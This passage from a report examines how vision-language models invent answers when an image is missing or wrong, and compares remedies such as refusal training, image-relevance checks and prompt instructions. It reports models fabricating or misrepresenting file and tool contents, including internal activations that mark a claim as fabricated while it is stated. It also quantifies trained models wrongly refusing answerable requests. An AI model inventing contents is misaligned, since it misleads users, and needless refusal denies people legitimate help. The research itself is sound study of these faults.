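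OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a large model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna, but the company ran the simulated conversations only with Sol. OpenAI also reports that larger models tend to make fewer factual errors, but this doesn't show that they are better at noticing a missing picture. The missing-chart results for GPT-5 compare only GPT-5-thinking and o3, so they don't show how well the same training works on a small model.

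Anthropic measures a broader fault, "input hallucination", which its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) defines as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. In an automated audit of about 3,200 test scenarios, Opus 5 had a slightly worse average score for this than its predecessors, but the difference was within the expected noise. The score combines invented files with misreported ones, so it doesn't measure the mirage rate alone. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) also treats input hallucinations separately from factual errors and false premises.

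Anthropic also translated activations of an early version of Opus 5, from conversations that its monitoring had flagged, into short descriptions. In some of these conversations, the activations represented a claim as fabricated while the model was stating it. Training might therefore be able to use a signal that already exists, at least for invented facts.

### Training with blank and wrong images

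OpenAI changed many things at once, so Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), is a better test of this kind of training. They applied the same two-stage procedure to ten open-weight models and tested each before and after.

The first stage is meant to make ignoring the image costly, since ordinary training often penalises it only slightly. In the theory behind it, the model sees a question with the right image and with several wrong ones. The advantage of an image is how much more probable it makes the correct answer than no image does:

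advantage = log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question, no image)

The training loss is low if the right image has a much larger advantage than the others:

loss = −log [exp(advantage of the right image) ÷ sum of exp(advantage) over all the images]

Suppose the right map shows France in blue and four wrong maps show it in other colours. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 90% with the right map and 10% with each of the others, its loss is −log₂(0.9 ÷ 1.3), or 0.53 bits. A model that ignores the maps gives "blue" the same probability every time, so its loss is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The contrast therefore rewards using the map, but it cannot lower the loss by more than the information the image adds. In the earlier example of the Central line, whose colour is nearly always red, the image added only 0.29 bits, so even this training would do little to make a model use it.

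The probability without an image is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the loss. The contrast therefore can't teach a model what to say when there is no image. Ahmed and colleagues checked this by training a model on this exact loss, and its mirage rate changed little. The first stage of TIDE uses a simpler contrast that ignores the answer. It trains the component that passes image features to the language model so that a question's representation matches the right image better than four others. The mathematical result does not cover this version.

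The second stage teaches the model to decline to answer. Each of 3,000 training questions appears four times: with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of another kind. With the proper image, the model learns to give the ordinary answer. With the black image, it learns to reply that it can't answer because the image is blank, and with either wrong image, that the image doesn't show what the question is about. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the language part of the model.

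They then tested the models on 1,000 questions that shared no images or wording with the training questions. They trained some models more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 trained versions. Mirage rates on black and wrong images fell in every version, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image supplied | Measure | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
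|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, another kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Proper | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

In all 15 versions, wrong images of the same kind as the correct one caused more of the remaining mirages than any other problem. If a question asked for France's colour on a map of Europe, a trained model would probably report that it had a black rectangle or a photograph of a dog instead, but it might still take the colour from a rainfall map.

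Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second stage. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%, and adding it before the second made little difference. Running it afterwards undid much of what this model had learned about declining wrong images. The results therefore support practice with bad images much more than they support the theory behind the contrast.

### What the training examples must contain

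To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of them, using only the second stage. They tested each version on 500 other questions. The first four columns of numbers are mirage rates.

| Examples used in training | Black | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, another kind | All three | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
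| Proper and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Proper and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Proper images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.4% |

The last row shows the effect of generic refusal training. The model practised declining questions that had no answer, but always with a proper image. It declined in the same words as the other versions, yet it produced more mirages than the original model. It had learned to refuse certain questions without learning to check whether the image could support an answer. Two further training runs gave similar results. This training still led to slightly fewer mirages than practice with answerable questions alone, which had raised the mirage rate to 96%.

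Practice with black images didn't carry over to wrong ones either. It eliminated mirages on black images, but when the model was then given wrong images, it answered 92% of the questions as if the images were the right ones. Testing only with black images would have missed this failure.

Other details mattered less. Choosing wrong images at random (5.8%) worked about as well as carefully selecting some of the same kind and some of a different kind (6.1%). Using the same refusal for every bad image also worked about as well (5.5%).

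The training carried over to new subjects. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of the ten benchmarks out of the second stage and tested the model on it, the mirage rate averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after full training on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with almost no change in accuracy.

The training also made the model much less sensitive to the wording of the request. The instruction to answer directly doubled the original model's mirage rate, but it raised the rate of a model trained with both stages only from 13.9% to 15.6%. GPT-5.2's failures with strict formats are therefore probably avoidable. However, these tests always supplied some image, so they don't show how a trained model responds when nothing is attached.

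### The cost of declining more often

False abstention varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but declined 44% of questions with proper images, while another had a mirage rate of 13.5% and declined 6%.

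Much of this variation comes from how readily each version declines, which a developer can adjust after training. Ahmed and colleagues changed the score of the token that begins a refusal, which shifts the balance between answering and declining as adding a constant to the commit-abstain margin would. For one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced false abstention from 29% to 10% but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to 10%.

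Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often pictures are missing. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests arrive with a black image and the rest with the right one. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the original model would invent about seven answers and wrongly decline 26 requests. The trained model would invent almost none but wrongly decline about 147. Training would therefore prevent about seven invented answers but add about 120 wrong refusals. That might be acceptable for X-rays, where someone can check the file and try again, but it would be irritating in an app that answers questions about holiday photographs.

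The extra refusals may have replaced fewer correct answers than this suggests. Accuracy on proper images was 47% before training and between 46% and 53% after. Some of the refusals probably replaced wrong answers, and training on the benchmarks' answers may have made up for those that replaced correct ones.

TIDE also teaches only plain refusals, never replies with a labelled guess such as "I can't see the map, but the Central line is normally red." A model trained this way may stop giving useful guesses as well as unfounded ones. Adding labelled guesses to the training replies might prevent this, but the model might then start guessing France's colour too.

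### Checking the picture before the model answers

A separate program can check whether an image fits the question, so the answering model's willingness to decline matters less. Miah and colleagues developed one such check, TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment). It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and works without access to the model that answers the question.

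CLIP divides an image into small patches and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, TC-LIA measures how closely every patch matches the question and averages the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, some patches should match better in later layers. For a question about France on a map, these might be the patches that show France. TC-LIA combines four measurements into a score:

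score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

A simple check of the pixels first catches blank images. The final match compares the whole image with the question at the end of processing. The late match is the patch average over the second half of the layers. The gain is the late match minus the patch average over the first half, and the slope is the overall trend. The system declines to answer if the score is too low.

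TC-LIA sorted 83.5% of the 19,004 samples correctly as related, unrelated or blank. It let through 10% of the blank and wrong images, whereas the 14 vision-language models produced mirages for 76–100% of them when told to give bare answers. But TC-LIA also rejected many proper images. Errors other than mirages made up 9% of all samples. Most of these were probably rejections of proper images, because TC-LIA detects nearly every blank image, and they could amount to up to 36% of the proper images. Miah and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine TC-LIA with other signals, including the model's own judgement of the image. At its most accurate, the classifier let through 8.5% of the blank and wrong images and rejected at most 21% of the proper ones.

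The images that are hard for a trained model are also hard for TC-LIA. On chest X-rays, its score was no better than chance at telling the right patient's X-ray from another's. A rainfall map of Europe would presumably match a question about France almost as well as a political map would.

The layer-by-layer measurements also add little to simply comparing the whole image with the question. CLIP's final match alone separated related from unrelated images slightly better than the combined score (an AUROC of 0.824 against 0.814). A newer matching model, SigLIP, did better than TC-LIA when both also had the pixel check (0.908 against 0.880). These checks are attractive because they are fast and work with closed models such as GPT-5.4. All the processing before the answer took about 0.17 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the answer.

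Checking whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly is much less effective. Miah and colleagues sampled 11 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured how much their meanings varied, which gave an AUROC of 0.606. Rewording the question gave 0.550, barely above chance. A model that has never seen the map may say that the Central line is red every time, so consistent answers don't show that it had the map.

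Comparing answers with and without the image, as Ben-Levi and colleagues did to label mirages, tests more directly whether the image made a difference. But it can also flag correct readings, and it can't be used when no image arrived. Ahmed and colleagues used the probes from that research as a detector, which gave a mirage rate of 13.1% and an accuracy of 39%. Training with the second stage of TIDE gave a mirage rate of 6.4% and an accuracy of 51%.

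The software that sends the request can check whether an image is attached and tell the user if it is missing, so none of these methods is needed in that case.

### What prompt wording achieves

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to check the image. Ahmed and colleagues compared two such instructions with TIDE and two outside checks, all on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The hidden-state probe reads the model's activations. The TIDE figures come from one of the more cautious training runs.

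| Remedy | Mirages on bad images | False abstention | Correct answers with proper images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP check | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Hidden-state probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the image doesn't help | 7.0% | 38.0% | – |
| Instruction to classify the image first | 0.8% | 71.4% | – |

Every remedy greatly reduced mirages but also caused many refusals. TIDE kept more correct answers than the two checks, which can only discard the original model's answers. On other models, at the same rate of false abstention, TIDE had a lower mirage rate than the SigLIP check in nine of 13 comparisons and a higher rate in one.

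Instructions work much better on some models than on others. When Miah and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the image before answering, it accepted 15% of the bad images, down from a mirage rate of 76% with the bare-answer prompt. It made so few other errors that it can't have rejected more than about 3% of the proper images. GPT-5.4 also improved a great deal and rejected at most 2% of the proper images. Not all of the improvement came from closer inspection of the images, because the new prompt also gave the models a way to report a bad image, which the bare-answer prompt lacked.

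Some weaker models still accepted most bad images. Phi-3.5-Vision instead labelled almost everything as unrelated, so it had a low mirage rate but was useless. The wording of the instruction also matters. With the prompt from Miah and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly rejected proper images less than half as often as in the test by Ahmed and colleagues. A developer would have to test a prompt on both proper and missing images before relying on it.

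### Remedies for a text-only model

A text-only model can't use TIDE or TC-LIA as they stand, because both need an image to compare with the question. OpenAI's approach transfers more easily, since a developer can remove a paragraph from a request as easily as a picture, but the evidence for its effect on text is weaker. GPT-5-thinking declined 53% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, only nine percentage points more than o3. That score also doesn't count answerable questions that a model wrongly declines, so some of the gain could come from declining more questions of every kind.

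The experiments with TIDE suggest how to design better training examples. A developer could take a passage that says "France is shown in blue", delete that sentence from a copy, and ask for France's colour with each version. The target would be "blue" for the first version and a report that the map is missing for the second. Since the question stays the same, the model could not succeed just by learning which questions to refuse. The answerable version would also discourage the model from refusing when the text contains the answer. Ordinary examples of "I don't know" may not be enough, since they can teach a model to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects, and France is familiar. The paired method remains to be tested on passages with missing figures.

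Software that drops a map from a text can leave a note in its place, such as "[map not included]", like the placeholders in the missing-lines test. This can help without any further training of the model. The note should cause few false abstentions, although a model might abstain even when a sentence elsewhere in the passage gives the colour.

If the passage's map is already missing and no note marks its absence, a developer can ask the question once with the passage and once without it. If the model answers "blue" both times, the passage may have contributed nothing. But, as with images, this check would also flag a correct answer that the model could have guessed. For open-weight models, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on internal contributions is more promising, because it reduced false abstention on text questions and also improved accuracy. It would still need testing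 on passages that mention a missing picture.
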